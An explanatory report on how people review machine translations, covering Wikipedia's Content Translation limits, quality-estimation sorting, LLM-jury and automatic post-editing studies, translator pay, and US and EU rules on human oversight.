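Some people can read a second language better than they can write it, which places them between those who know both languages well and those who know only one. Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, studied 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with intermediate English. Each had a 30-minute text chat with a native English speaker about choosing a home. The immigrants wrote in Chinese, and a neural system translated their messages into English.

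One group could label each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the other person also saw. A second group could edit the English before sending it. A third could edit it with the help of two paraphrases from a large language model.

| | Labelling | Editing | Editing with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control (1–7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| New topics per conversation | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
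| Immigrants' follow-up messages per topic | 3.76 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Agreement at the end (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

People who could edit felt more in control and raised more topics, but they discussed each topic in less depth and ended with less shared understanding. The researchers measured shared understanding by having both people rank five considerations, such as cost and nearby schools, by their importance to the family looking for a home, and then comparing the rankings.

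Xiao and colleagues suggest that editing in a second language took attention away from the conversation, but participants in all three groups reported about the same workload. The labels may also have helped by warning the other person which messages to treat with caution. The study did not measure whether the edits made the English more accurate. It showed that a greater feeling of control can go with worse communication. The native speakers did not notice a significant difference in how much control their partners had.

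People can also use limited language skills to decide which sentences need a professional translator. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Forty-five people listened to French passages and read English translations by Whisper, a neural speech translation system, then accepted each sentence or replaced it with a professional translation. A computer program used the resulting English text to answer a question. Players gained up to 12 points if the answer was right and lost six if a translation error they had missed made it wrong. Each replacement reduced the reward, so replacing every sentence earned nothing.

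Over 16 passages, players with intermediate or fluent French learned to choose better. Those with only basic French did not improve their scores, because they tended to replace more sentences to be safe, which used up the points they gained from better answers. Players relied mostly on signs in the English, such as unnatural or incomplete wording.

Some players also saw error highlights. They got more answers right than players without help (70 percent against 65) but earned fewer points on average (39 against 47), because they often replaced whatever the software had marked. The lower average came from the fluent French speakers, who averaged 43 points with highlights and 71 without. Players with basic French did slightly better with highlights, averaging 42 points against 40. These groups had only four or five people each, and the software worked from a correct English transcript, which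 real users would not have. If larger trials show the same pattern, highlights could be worth showing to people who can't judge the source, though they could distract people who can.

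## Wikipedia's translation tool: a limit on unedited machine text

Wikipedia's volunteers translate articles from one language edition into another, and nobody tests whether they know both languages. Instead, the site's software, Content Translation, measures how much of the machine's text a volunteer has left unchanged and blocks publication if the share is too high.

The tool shows the source article beside the draft. For each paragraph, the user can insert a machine translation, with a choice of services for some languages, or start with an empty paragraph. The tool also looks for matching links and categories. When it came to English Wikipedia in 2015, it used Apertium, a system based on hand-written rules. The tool's developers stressed in The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that users could switch machine translation off. Most of the services added since then are neural.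 By April 2024, volunteers had created more than two million articles with the tool, according to Velaga's *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles* (2024), an analysis for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

### How the software counts changes

HTER counts the edits a person has made. Content Translation counts roughly the opposite:

unmodified share = machine's words still in the text ÷ words in the longer of the two versions

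Until 2025 the calculation ignored word order. Correcting "The fast is rabbit" to "The rabbit is fast" counted as no change, as the developers noted in *Consider reordering of words in the calculations for the machine translation limit* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where they track bugs and planned changes. The calculation also missed some corrections that changed the meaning. If the machine had written "You may take this medicine with alcohol but not with milk", a volunteer could have swapped "alcohol" and "milk", and the unmodified share would still have been 100 percent.

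The developers first considered comparing the two versions position by position, but one of them noticed that adding a single word at the start would make the whole paragraph look rewritten. They turned instead to methods that identify added, removed or moved words, so that inserting "very" in "This is a cute cat" counts as changing one word in six. In one test, a volunteer had moved part of a sentence, and the unmodified share was 100 percent under the old method and 89 percent under the new one. In another, where two halves of a paragraph had changed places, the shares were 100 and 53 percent. The developers adopted a new calculation in mid-2025.

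Suppose the machine produces a 50-word paragraph about a medicine for an encyclopedia article. One sentence wrongly says patients can take the medicine with alcohol, and the rest is correct. The table shows how the default limits, 85 percent for a paragraph and 95 percent for a whole article, affect two imaginary volunteers.

| What the volunteer does | Unmodified share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares every sentence with the source and inserts "not" | 50 ÷ 51 = 98% | A warning, and no publication if the rest of the article has changed as little |
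| Replaces ten words with synonyms without looking at the source | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | No warning |

The careful volunteer gets the warning despite correcting the only error, while the careless one can publish the error. Under the old method, the careful volunteer's share would have been 100 percent if "not" had also appeared elsewhere in the paragraph.

### Warnings, blocks and local limits

The developers have repeatedly adjusted the limits. An early design in Wikimedia Phabricator's *CX2* warned users about any paragraph with more than 50 percent unmodified text. The developers later raised the threshold to 80 percent and then to 85, because the warnings also appeared on paragraphs that users might have reviewed well, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust default paragraph limit for MT from 80% to 85%* explains. Users can mark a warning as resolved, but the developers did not want to trust these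 marks blindly. They proposed in Wikimedia Phabricator to raise the limit for paragraphs with resolved warnings to only 95 percent, so the careful volunteer's paragraph, at 98 percent, would still have counted as a problem.

The limit for whole articles was originally 99 percent, which stopped little except raw machine output. The proposal to lower it to 95 percent, also in Wikimedia Phabricator, lists the stricter limits that language communities had requested. Vietnamese Wikipedia chose 90 percent, Armenian 80, Czech 79, Indonesian, Assamese and Telugu 70, and Kurdish 45. Under the Kurdish limit, the careless volunteer would have to change another 18 of the 50 words.

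A strict limit also catches text that should stay the same. Indonesian Wikipedia began with a limit of 30 percent, although the developers warned on Wikimedia Phabricator that translators are often right to leave names, references, templates and short headings unchanged. The limit later rose to 40 percent and then to 70 percent.

An average for the whole article can hide unedited paragraphs. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust publishing restrictions based on the number of paragraphs affected* describes how, in 2019, the developers began to count problem paragraphs as well. A tester inserted ten unedited paragraphs, then pasted in meaningless filler until the machine's share of the article fell to 24 percent. The software still blocked publication because the article had ten problem paragraphs, which was then the blocking threshold. After users complained that the rule was too strict, the developers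 raised the threshold to 50. Articles with ten to 49 problem paragraphs instead went into a category for other volunteers to review. For anyone whose translation had been deleted in the past month, the developers raised the blocking threshold from five to ten.

A later proposal in Wikimedia Phabricator would have combined these rules in a single limit for the whole article:

limit = i − i/3 (if the user had a translation deleted in the past month) − i/6 (if there are two or more problem paragraphs) + (r/p) × i/12

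Here i is the community's usual limit, p is the number of problem paragraphs and r is the number of those the user has marked as reviewed. An Indonesian user with a recent deletion and five problem paragraphs, all marked as reviewed, would have a limit of 70 − 23.3 − 11.7 + 5.8, or 40.8 percent. Without the deletion, the limit would be 64.2 percent. The user's record therefore affects the limit much more than marking paragraphs as reviewed does.

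### What happened to the articles

Velaga examined about half a million articles that volunteers made with the tool in 2022 and 2023. The median volunteer changed 17 percent of the text, and a quarter changed 8 percent or less. Half of the translations took 13 minutes or less from start to last update, and a quarter took no more than four minutes, although the median article contained about four kilobytes of text and markup. These figures exclude work that some volunteers finish later in Wikipedia's ordinary editor.

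Over a two-year period, Wikipedia's editors deleted about 3 percent of the articles made with the tool and about 12 percent of other new articles. Neisler and Velaga's *Deletion statistics comparison* (2024) shows a gap in every quarter from 2021 to mid-2024. The deletion rate for translated articles stayed between 2.1 and 5.7 percent, while the rate for other articles never fell below 10.7 percent.

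This does not show that the limits work. Editors often delete new articles because the subject isn't notable enough, and the subject of a translated article already has an article in another edition. Translated articles also don't have a lower deletion rate everywhere. On Uzbek Wikipedia, editors deleted 13 percent of the 15,340 articles that volunteers made with the tool between April and June 2024, compared with 3 percent of other new articles.

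A low deletion rate can also mean that articles are going unchecked. Editors deleted only 1.6 percent of translated articles in editions outside the fifty largest, but 7.4 percent in those ranked 11th to 20th. Velaga suspects that the small editions have too few active editors to keep up with new articles, and that their standards may differ.

The limits rest on the assumption that more editing makes a better article. In Velaga's data, volunteers had changed an average of 34 percent of the text in articles that were later deleted and 25 percent in those that survived. These averages exclude people making their first edit, but the pattern was similar for them. In a statistical model that controlled for user experience, article length and other factors, an increase in human changes from 10 to 20 percent was associated with a 7 percent higher probability of deletion, a small relative increase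 (for example, from 5 percent to about 5.4 percent).

Velaga concludes that human changes do not necessarily improve a translation. Another explanation is that poor machine translations need more changes and often remain poor afterwards. Heavy editing was also associated with lower quality in the French–English half of the 2014 Stanford trial, where the machine translations were good. Wikipedia's software blocks the least edited translations, so its data can't show how they would have fared.

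Deletion is a weak measure of accuracy. One of the best predictors of an article's survival was whether it met a quality standard. An article meets the standard if it passes five of six tests, which check for an image, a category, and enough length, sections, references and links. About 112,000 of the translated articles met the standard, and editors deleted almost none of them. None of the tests compares the translation with its source, so an article that reverses a medical warning could pass all six.

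### Blocked translators and hurried ones

In April 2025 a volunteer translating an article on war propaganda into Serbian could not publish it because the software reported that 100 percent of the text was unchanged. He took this to mean that the text was still in English and reported a bug. Both sides had a point in the discussion that followed, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated*. The volunteer said that machine translation now needed little correction, and asked whether "you must superficially change machine translation, even if it good enough". Another Serbian speaker found mistakes in some paragraphs but agreed that the software also rejected correct passages.

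The volunteer corrected the most noticeable errors in the tool and planned to fix the rest in the ordinary editor, which he found more comfortable. The software could not account for corrections he had yet to make. One developer conceded that "the tool itself doesn't know how good the machine translation is". Another developer explained that the limit also exists because most communities do not accept pure machine output as an editor's own work. The second developer acknowledged that the restriction seems counterintuitive as machine translation improves. The volunteer replied that he might be better off pasting the text into Google's translator.

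A volunteer could get around the limit by starting with an empty paragraph and pasting in a translation from a chatbot, because the software would have no machine version to compare it with. The filler in the 2019 test lowered the machine's share because the software treated pasted text as the user's own. The limit therefore mainly constrains people who use the tool's own machine translation.

The time a user spends on a translation is a second possible sign of whether they have read it. Contests that reward volunteers for the number of articles they create had led to bursts of hasty work. In Velaga's data, users whose translations were deleted had made an average of 301 translations in the preceding 15 days, compared with 73 for users whose translations survived. In 2024 the developers added a waiting period, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Limit the publication of fast unreviewed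 translations*. The expected minimum is one minute per paragraph, up to ten minutes for an article. Someone who publishes a ten-paragraph translation after 30 seconds has to wait before starting another and sees a request to review the last one.

This rule has the same weakness as the limit on unmodified text, since a user can wait ten minutes without reading anything. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust the limit for the publication of fast unreviewed translations* reports that the rule also held up people who publish a short first version and extend it later.

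A user could also avoid the wait by opening many translations in separate browser tabs and then publishing them one after another, because the software checked the time only when someone started a translation. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block publishing of fast unreviewed translations* proposes to fix this after a surge of translations on the Wikipedia in Hausa, a West African language. In 14 days, that edition received about 11,000 translations that the software had tagged as largely unmodified, most of them from a single user. That is nearly 800 a day, which would take a reader 13 hours at one minute each.

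The tag identified the articles, but someone who reads Hausa still has to check them. In a small edition, one person can produce translations far faster than the other volunteers can review them. Unchecked text may also end up in the training data of later translation systems, a particular risk for languages with little other writing online.

### Restricting who may translate

English Wikipedia restricted who could use the tool instead of relying on a percentage limit. In July 2016, editors on *Administrators' noticeboard/CXT* (2016) reviewed articles made with the tool. One thought the garbled articles outweighed the useful ones and that favouring quantity over quality might suit smaller editions, "but not here". Another saw no problem with some articles but was appalled by the general standard.

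The community then set up a filter that lets only "extended confirmed" editors publish with the tool. To qualify, an account normally needs to be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. Machine translation into English stayed off even for these editors. In 2017 one experienced user argued in Wikimedia Phabricator that the filter made this restriction unnecessary, but the request stalled because nobody could point to a community decision in favour of machine translation. Both restrictions were still in place in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. German Wikipedia had also switched off machine translation because its community likewise felt that it produced too many poor articles.

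Wikimedia's data give some support to a rule based on experience. Editors deleted 23 percent of translations that were the user's first edit, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A 2025 analysis, summarised in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up analysis of factors affecting deletion rate of translated articles*, found that the number of articles a person had already created predicted a translation's survival better than any other factor examined, including their total number of edits and whether they had used the translation tool before. But the rule selects people who know what Wikipedia expects of an article, and someone can create hundreds of English articles without knowing enough German to notice a missing "nicht" ("not").

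Large language models can also add plausible statements that the source does not contain. In March 2026, *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quoted a report by the news site 404 Media about contributors paid to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Editors had found invented content in the translations, restricted some of the contributors and introduced new policies. Holwerda, a former professional translator, blames the belief that translation consists of replacing words.

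*Ten thousand translated articles*, an opinion piece by 7804j about the translation project OKA, argues that translating a well-sourced article can do more good than writing a new one, because the research and structure already exist. But the references support only what the original article says. A false sentence added by the model may appear beside a genuine footnote and look better supported than an ordinary mistake. Content Translation's limit would not detect it, because the software compares the draft with the machine's output, not with the source article.

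According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Нема довіри* (2026), Wikipedia rules announced in March 2026 prohibit using text generated by large language models to create or edit articles, on the ground that it often breaks the site's core policies. The two exceptions allow editors to use a model to help with translation, and to help polish their own writing if they do not insert generated passages.

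## Which segments a person reviews: automatic sorting and legal duties

Wikipedia's software blocks machine translations that a volunteer has hardly changed, whereas many commercial publishers let software choose which machine-translated segments can skip human review. This software uses quality estimation, as error highlights do, but it scores each segment as a whole, and the score determines whether a person reviews it.

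### Publish, correct or send to a person

According to the website of Smartling, a translation software company, segments that score below a threshold go to a human reviewer, and those above it go out without a manual check. Customers can also sort by language, type of content and risk. tcworld's *A practical guide to machine translation quality prediction* describes a workflow in which the software labels each segment "verified" or "not verified", and the verified ones skip post-editing.

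Some companies add automatic post-editing, in which a second program rewrites the machine's translation. Crowdin, which runs a translation platform, says a product called EPIC approves and locks about half of all segments on average and sends the rest to automatic post-editing. This vendor figure measures work saved and doesn't show how many errors the locked segments contain.

In *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (2021), Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues warned that skipping post-editing for segments that score above a threshold could harm quality because the scores are not fully accurate. The vendor Phrase, in *Why the post-editing paradigm is breaking down in the age of LLMs*, also describes the reliability of such scores as limited for fine-grained judgements that depend on context.

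### A jury of language models

In *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, Norris and Yanishevsky (2026) of Smartling tested whether several large language models together can identify which translations are fit to publish without human review. They counted a segment as publishable if professional linguists had found no major or critical error in it. The texts came from logistics, IT and media companies and covered nine language pairs.

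In one version of the test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed the errors in a segment. A model's vote was 1 if it found nothing major or critical, and 0 otherwise. A formula then combined the votes:

chance that the segment is publishable = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is a model's vote and each w is that model's weight, which the researchers fitted to segments that linguists had already judged. For logistics, b was 0.629 and the weights were 0.134 for GPT, 0.691 for Claude and 0.109 for Gemini. The software published a segment if its chance was at least 65.6 percent.

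If all three models approve, z is 1.563 and the chance is 83 percent. If only Gemini approves, z is 0.738 and the chance is 68 percent, which is still above the threshold. The chance falls below it, to 65.2 percent, only if none of the models approves. So with these weights, the software would publish a logistics text even if two of the three models reported a critical error in it.

The researchers had chosen the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for publishable and unpublishable segments. F1 combines precision and recall. The juries' macro-F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, depending on the type of text and the instructions given to the models. If 85 of every 100 segments were publishable (an invented figure), software that approved everything would have an F1 of 0.92 for the publishable segments and zero for the others, which averages 0.46. The weakest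 juries may therefore have done little better than software that approved every segment.

Norris and Yanishevsky conclude that the results support fully automated decisions about what to publish, but their scores are weak evidence for that. They also argue that a jury corrects its best member more often than it wrongly overrules it. This was true in most conditions, but two of the juries did the reverse on the media texts. The test sets were small, with 60 to 149 segments per language pair. They list sorting live work with the jury as a future step, although Smartling already offers sorting by a different score.

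### Automatic correction in production

*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluated automatic post-editing at Welocalize, a large translation agency. A language model received the source, an existing translation, the client's style rules and similar sentences that people had already approved, and then corrected the translation. The researchers calculated automatic scores on 71,262 segments in ten languages. Sixty professional translators marked errors in a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced each version.

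One set-up corrected the output of Google Translate. The other followed the agency's usual practice, which is to use the translation memory where possible and machine translation for the rest. The table compares both with uncorrected Google Translate. The third column gives each system's share of the major and critical errors that the translators found in five systems.

| System | Edits per 100 words | Share of severe errors | Severe errors per segment, medical devices |
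|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 21 | 20.1% | 0.33 |
| Google Translate, then automatic post-editing | 12 | 13.7% | 0.22 |
| Memory and machine translation, then automatic post-editing | 11 | 21.7% | 0.33 |

The usual set-up needed the fewest edits, yet it had more severe errors than uncorrected Google Translate. The edit count and the error marks come from samples of different sizes, but the medicine leaflet shows the same contrast, since the sentence that reversed the warning needed only one edit.

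Nunziatini and Speroni suspect that fuzzy matches from the translation memory contribute to severe errors. These matches made up 19 percent of the segments but accounted for 33 percent of the severe errors. In the leaflet, the fuzzy match is the warning about milk. A model looking for clumsy machine output might improve the warning's style but leave "milk" where the German has "Alkohol". The researchers recommend filtering such matches or giving the model special instructions for them.

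The software skipped exact matches, which made up another 36 percent of the segments, to preserve text that people had already approved. The safety of skipping them therefore depends on how carefully those people read. If one of them once approved the reversed warning about alcohol, the software would skip it without running the language model, which might have detected the missing "not".

### How many errors get through

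Suppose a job of 1,000 machine-translated segments contains 20 serious errors. The software sends the 300 lowest-scoring segments to a reviewer, and these contain 14 of the errors, or 70 percent. If the reviewer fixes 80 percent of the errors in those segments, about 20 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 8.8 errors remain, including 6 in segments that nobody has read. The calculation is the same as for highlights, except that errors in unread segments have no chance of being fixed. The table compares this with other ways of using reviewers, assuming they also fix 80 percent of the errors they see.

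| Arrangement | Errors seen | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all 1,000 segments | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| One person reads the 300 with the lowest scores | 14 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Two people read the same 300, one after the other | 14 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| One person reads 300 chosen at random | 6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

Sorting is far better than a random sample of the same size, but it leaves more than twice as many errors as full review. Adding reviewers can't bring the number of errors below six, because six are in the 700 segments nobody reads. Six errors in hotel descriptions may never harm a reader, but in a medicine leaflet, one of them could be in the alcohol warning.

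Full review leaves fewer errors than sorting only if the reviewer stays alert for all 1,000 segments. If the share of errors fixed drops from 80 to 56 percent, full review leaves 8.8 errors, the same number as sorting. A drop of that size is plausible, since translators without highlights edited only 44 percent of the planted errors in *QE4PE*. About one segment in 21 has a serious error in the sorted list, compared with one in 50 in the whole job, which may help the reviewer concentrate. But if the reviewer fixes 44 percent either way, sorting leaves about 14 errors and full review about 11. Justifying sorting on grounds of safety rather than cost therefore requires evidence that people read a short list much more carefully than a long one. None of the production reports above measured this.

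### What reviewers expect to find

What reviewers are told about a text may affect how much they change. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, 15 professionals post-edited English–Czech translations from 13 neural systems, and 17 others then reviewed the results. The researchers told the reviewers that a text might be raw machine translation and asked them to correct only real errors. They included some unedited output from one of the best systems among the texts to review.

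The reviewers changed the raw output only slightly more than they changed the post-edited text. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the text before and after review was 0.92 for the raw translations and averaged 0.93 for the post-edited ones. The post-editors had changed the same system's output much more, with a similarity of 0.80. They also took about twice as long, at 8 seconds per word compared with the reviewers' 4, although these times varied a lot between people.

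Aleš Tamchyna, one of the researchers, called the finding "quite striking" in Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*. He suspected that the reviewers "expected the translations to already be correct", and wondered whether companies might skip post-editing and send machine output directly to a reviewer.

The rest of the data make that risky. When the reviewers graded the errors they found, the raw output averaged 0.83 per sentence on a severity scale, compared with 0.51 for all texts and 0.28 for the same system's output after post-editing. The reviewers evidently noticed that the raw text was worse. They may have fixed its serious errors with a few small edits that barely changed the similarity score, or they may have missed others. No third person checked the final text, so the study doesn't establish which happened.

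Expectation also can't explain everything, because the reviewers changed an existing human translation more than they changed the raw machine output (0.87 compared with 0.92). They may have found fewer reasons to stop in the fluent neural text.

Sorting segments by score itself affects what reviewers expect. It suggests to them that something is wrong with the segments on their list and gives them a reason to skip locked or "verified" segments, even when they can see those segments in the surrounding text.

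### Pay and deadlines

Some agencies pay post-editors according to how much the final text differs from the machine's output. Cinquemani, writing for the translation software company Bureau Works, says many translators fear they will earn less this way than at per-word rates.

If the translator of the medicine leaflet were paid in proportion to the edit rate, replacing three harmless words would earn three times as much as inserting the missing "not". Comparing a correct sentence with the German and leaving it unchanged would earn nothing, although the translator can't know it is correct without comparing them. A minimum rate per word would reduce this effect but not remove it.

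Paying for changes also encourages unnecessary ones, which can introduce errors. Iulia Mihalache and María-José Varela Salinas studied 20 students who post-edited ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a German text on inflation (*Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European Association*, European Association for Machine Translation, 2026). Of the 132 passages the researchers marked, 67 contained errors by ChatGPT, 28 contained errors the students introduced by over-editing, and 37 were acceptable rewordings. The students trusted fluent sentences with subtle mistakes in meaning and rewrote others that were already fine. Professionals would probably introduce fewer errors, but the figures in the table above are based on the assumption that reviewers introduce none.

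Paying by the word has a different drawback, because translators earn more per hour by reading faster. For *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professional translators in January and February 2026. They describe post-editing as becoming digital piecework, paid more for the quantity of text than for its quality.

One of them, an in-house medical translator, described pressure to use AI from managers who asked, "couldn't you go so much faster?" A legal translator compared drafting with AI to "boiling something on the stove", because you can't leave it unattended and remain responsible for the result. This translator was one of two with long careers who could refuse work that did not meet their standards. Others had less choice. In the European Language Industry Survey of 2025, which Chechelnitsky and colleagues cite,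 translators often reported that the client had machine-translated the text before it reached them. At the Canadian Parliament, by contrast, translators can decide whether to use the machine translation, according to another study in the conference proceedings.

Fear of losing work makes it harder to ask for more time. In a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work because of AI. AI Directory, summarising a report in the *Financial Times*, describes agencies that expect post-editing to take much less time than translation.

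A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each segment needs 2.5 hours for the 300 segments in the example and over eight hours for all 1,000. If the agency's deadline allows one hour for the 300, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to compare a long sentence with its source. Sorting then saves the agency money but gives the reviewer no extra time for the doubtful segments.

The interviews and surveys document the pressure on translators well, but they did not count missed errors, so it is still unknown how many errors translators miss because of that pressure. Chechelnitsky and colleagues also recruited their participants largely through personal networks and social media.

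### The US rule for health care

US law limits which machine translations a health-care provider may publish without human review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, and its regulations apply to nearly all health-care organisations (National Health Law Program, 2024). Slator reported that, under an earlier version of the regulations, the Department of Health and Human Services declined to prohibit automated translation because a ban might "unintentionally stifle innovation". The department issued the current version in April 2024, and it began to take effect that July, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*.

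The present rule permits machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it in any of three cases, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

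The medicine leaflet would meet at least the second condition, and so would the discharge instructions that physicians judged using back-translations. Those physicians could not have done the required review, however well they spotted errors. The American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access* explains that a qualified translator must be proficient in writing and understanding both English and the other language.

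All three conditions concern the text and its use, so a high quality score doesn't exempt a translation from review. The requirement also covers "the translation", with no exception for segments that the software rates as safe. The rule doesn't address sorting directly, but a hospital that sent a reviewer only the 300 lowest-scoring of the 1,000 segments in its discharge instructions would have trouble arguing that a qualified translator had reviewed the translation.

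The rule sets almost no standards for how the reviewer should work. It doesn't require a comparison with the source, set a minimum time or oblige the organisation to record what the reviewer changed. A translator who spends ten minutes skimming the Spanish for awkward phrases might count as having reviewed it. The wider duty offers some protection, because language services must be "accurate and timely", and regulators must consider how effective an organisation's written procedures are. But regulators would need records to judge that, and Dynamic Language, a company that sells language services to hospitals, claims that most organisations can't show which of their translations a person reviewed.

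The clause on machine translation was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, and the department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) explains that those parts concerned gender identity.

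Enforcement of language-access rules is less certain. In August 2025, NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) argued that new guidance from the Justice Department left the underlying civil rights law in place. In October 2026, the health department finalised a rule ending its use of the disparate-impact test under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Under that test, a practice can count as discrimination because it harms one group more than others, whatever the intention. The duty to have machine translations reviewed comes from a different law, so the change does not remove it. The change may still weaken complaints about poor translations, because a clinic that hands out a faulty leaflet rarely intends to discriminate.

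Many organisations elsewhere have no such rule. In the European Association's proceedings, David Orrego-Carmona and colleagues report a survey of charities and public bodies in the English West Midlands. Staff mostly used Google Translate, informally and out of necessity, and policies on machine translation were rare. Local government staff recognised the most risks, including legal and medical ones, but awareness of risk had not led to stronger rules.

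### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must allow the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

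Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An agency that allowed 12 seconds per segment would arguably not be supporting its reviewer, though the Act sets no minimum review time.

Most translation software falls outside Article 14 because translation is not in itself one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Those uses include helping authorities examine asylum applications and helping courts interpret facts and law. Software that translated an asylum seeker's testimony for an official assessing the claim might count as one of these uses. But the Act exempts systems that only prepare for an assessment and pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people. Its introductory recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example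 of such preparation.

A translation can affect a decision more than that example suggests. If an applicant says that she did not leave home before March and the software drops the "not", the official compares a false statement with the rest of her file and may decide that she is lying. When the translation is the only version the official can read, it can influence the decision as much as any recommendation. The exemption would depend on whether the system poses a significant risk in that use, and a provider could not safely assume that every translation is merely preparatory.

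These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026).

Article 14 goes further than the American rule in describing what the overseer must be able to do. But it doesn't require a person to read every output, so a system that published high-scoring segments unread might comply if the provider showed this was proportionate to the risk. Its provision on automation bias is also modest. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still miss a "not" in a fluent sentence, and the post-editors who saw highlights were poor judges of what the software had done for them. The article requires stronger protection only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition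 in public places, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

### The post-editing standard

The international standard ISO 18587, published in 2017, comes closest to describing the reviewer's work. It covers full post-editing, which aims for a text that readers can't distinguish from a human translation. It requires post-editors to refer to the source text and make sure that nothing has been added or left out. In the leaflet, that means checking whether "nicht" has an equivalent in the English.

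The standard also requires a post-editor to have a degree in translation or a related subject, a degree in another field and two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. It recommends keeping as much of the machine's output as possible. This discourages the needless rewriting seen in the student study, but it may encourage people to accept doubtful wording.

ISO 18587 is voluntary and dates from a time when agencies usually gave the post-editor the whole text. Even if an agency follows it fully for the 300 segments on the reviewer's list, the other 700 will still contain six serious errors. The standard doesn't set a reading speed or form of payment, so a qualified post-editor may have the right instructions but too little time to follow them.

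Neither of the two laws nor the standard requires an organisation to measure how many serious errors its reviewers miss. An agency could find out by planting errors in a test copy of a job before the software sorts it, as researchers have done in studies of error highlights. If it planted 20 errors and the software sent 14 to the reviewer, who fixed 11, the agency would know that the threshold had let six through and the reviewer had missed three. It could then decide whether to lower the threshold or give the reviewer more time.
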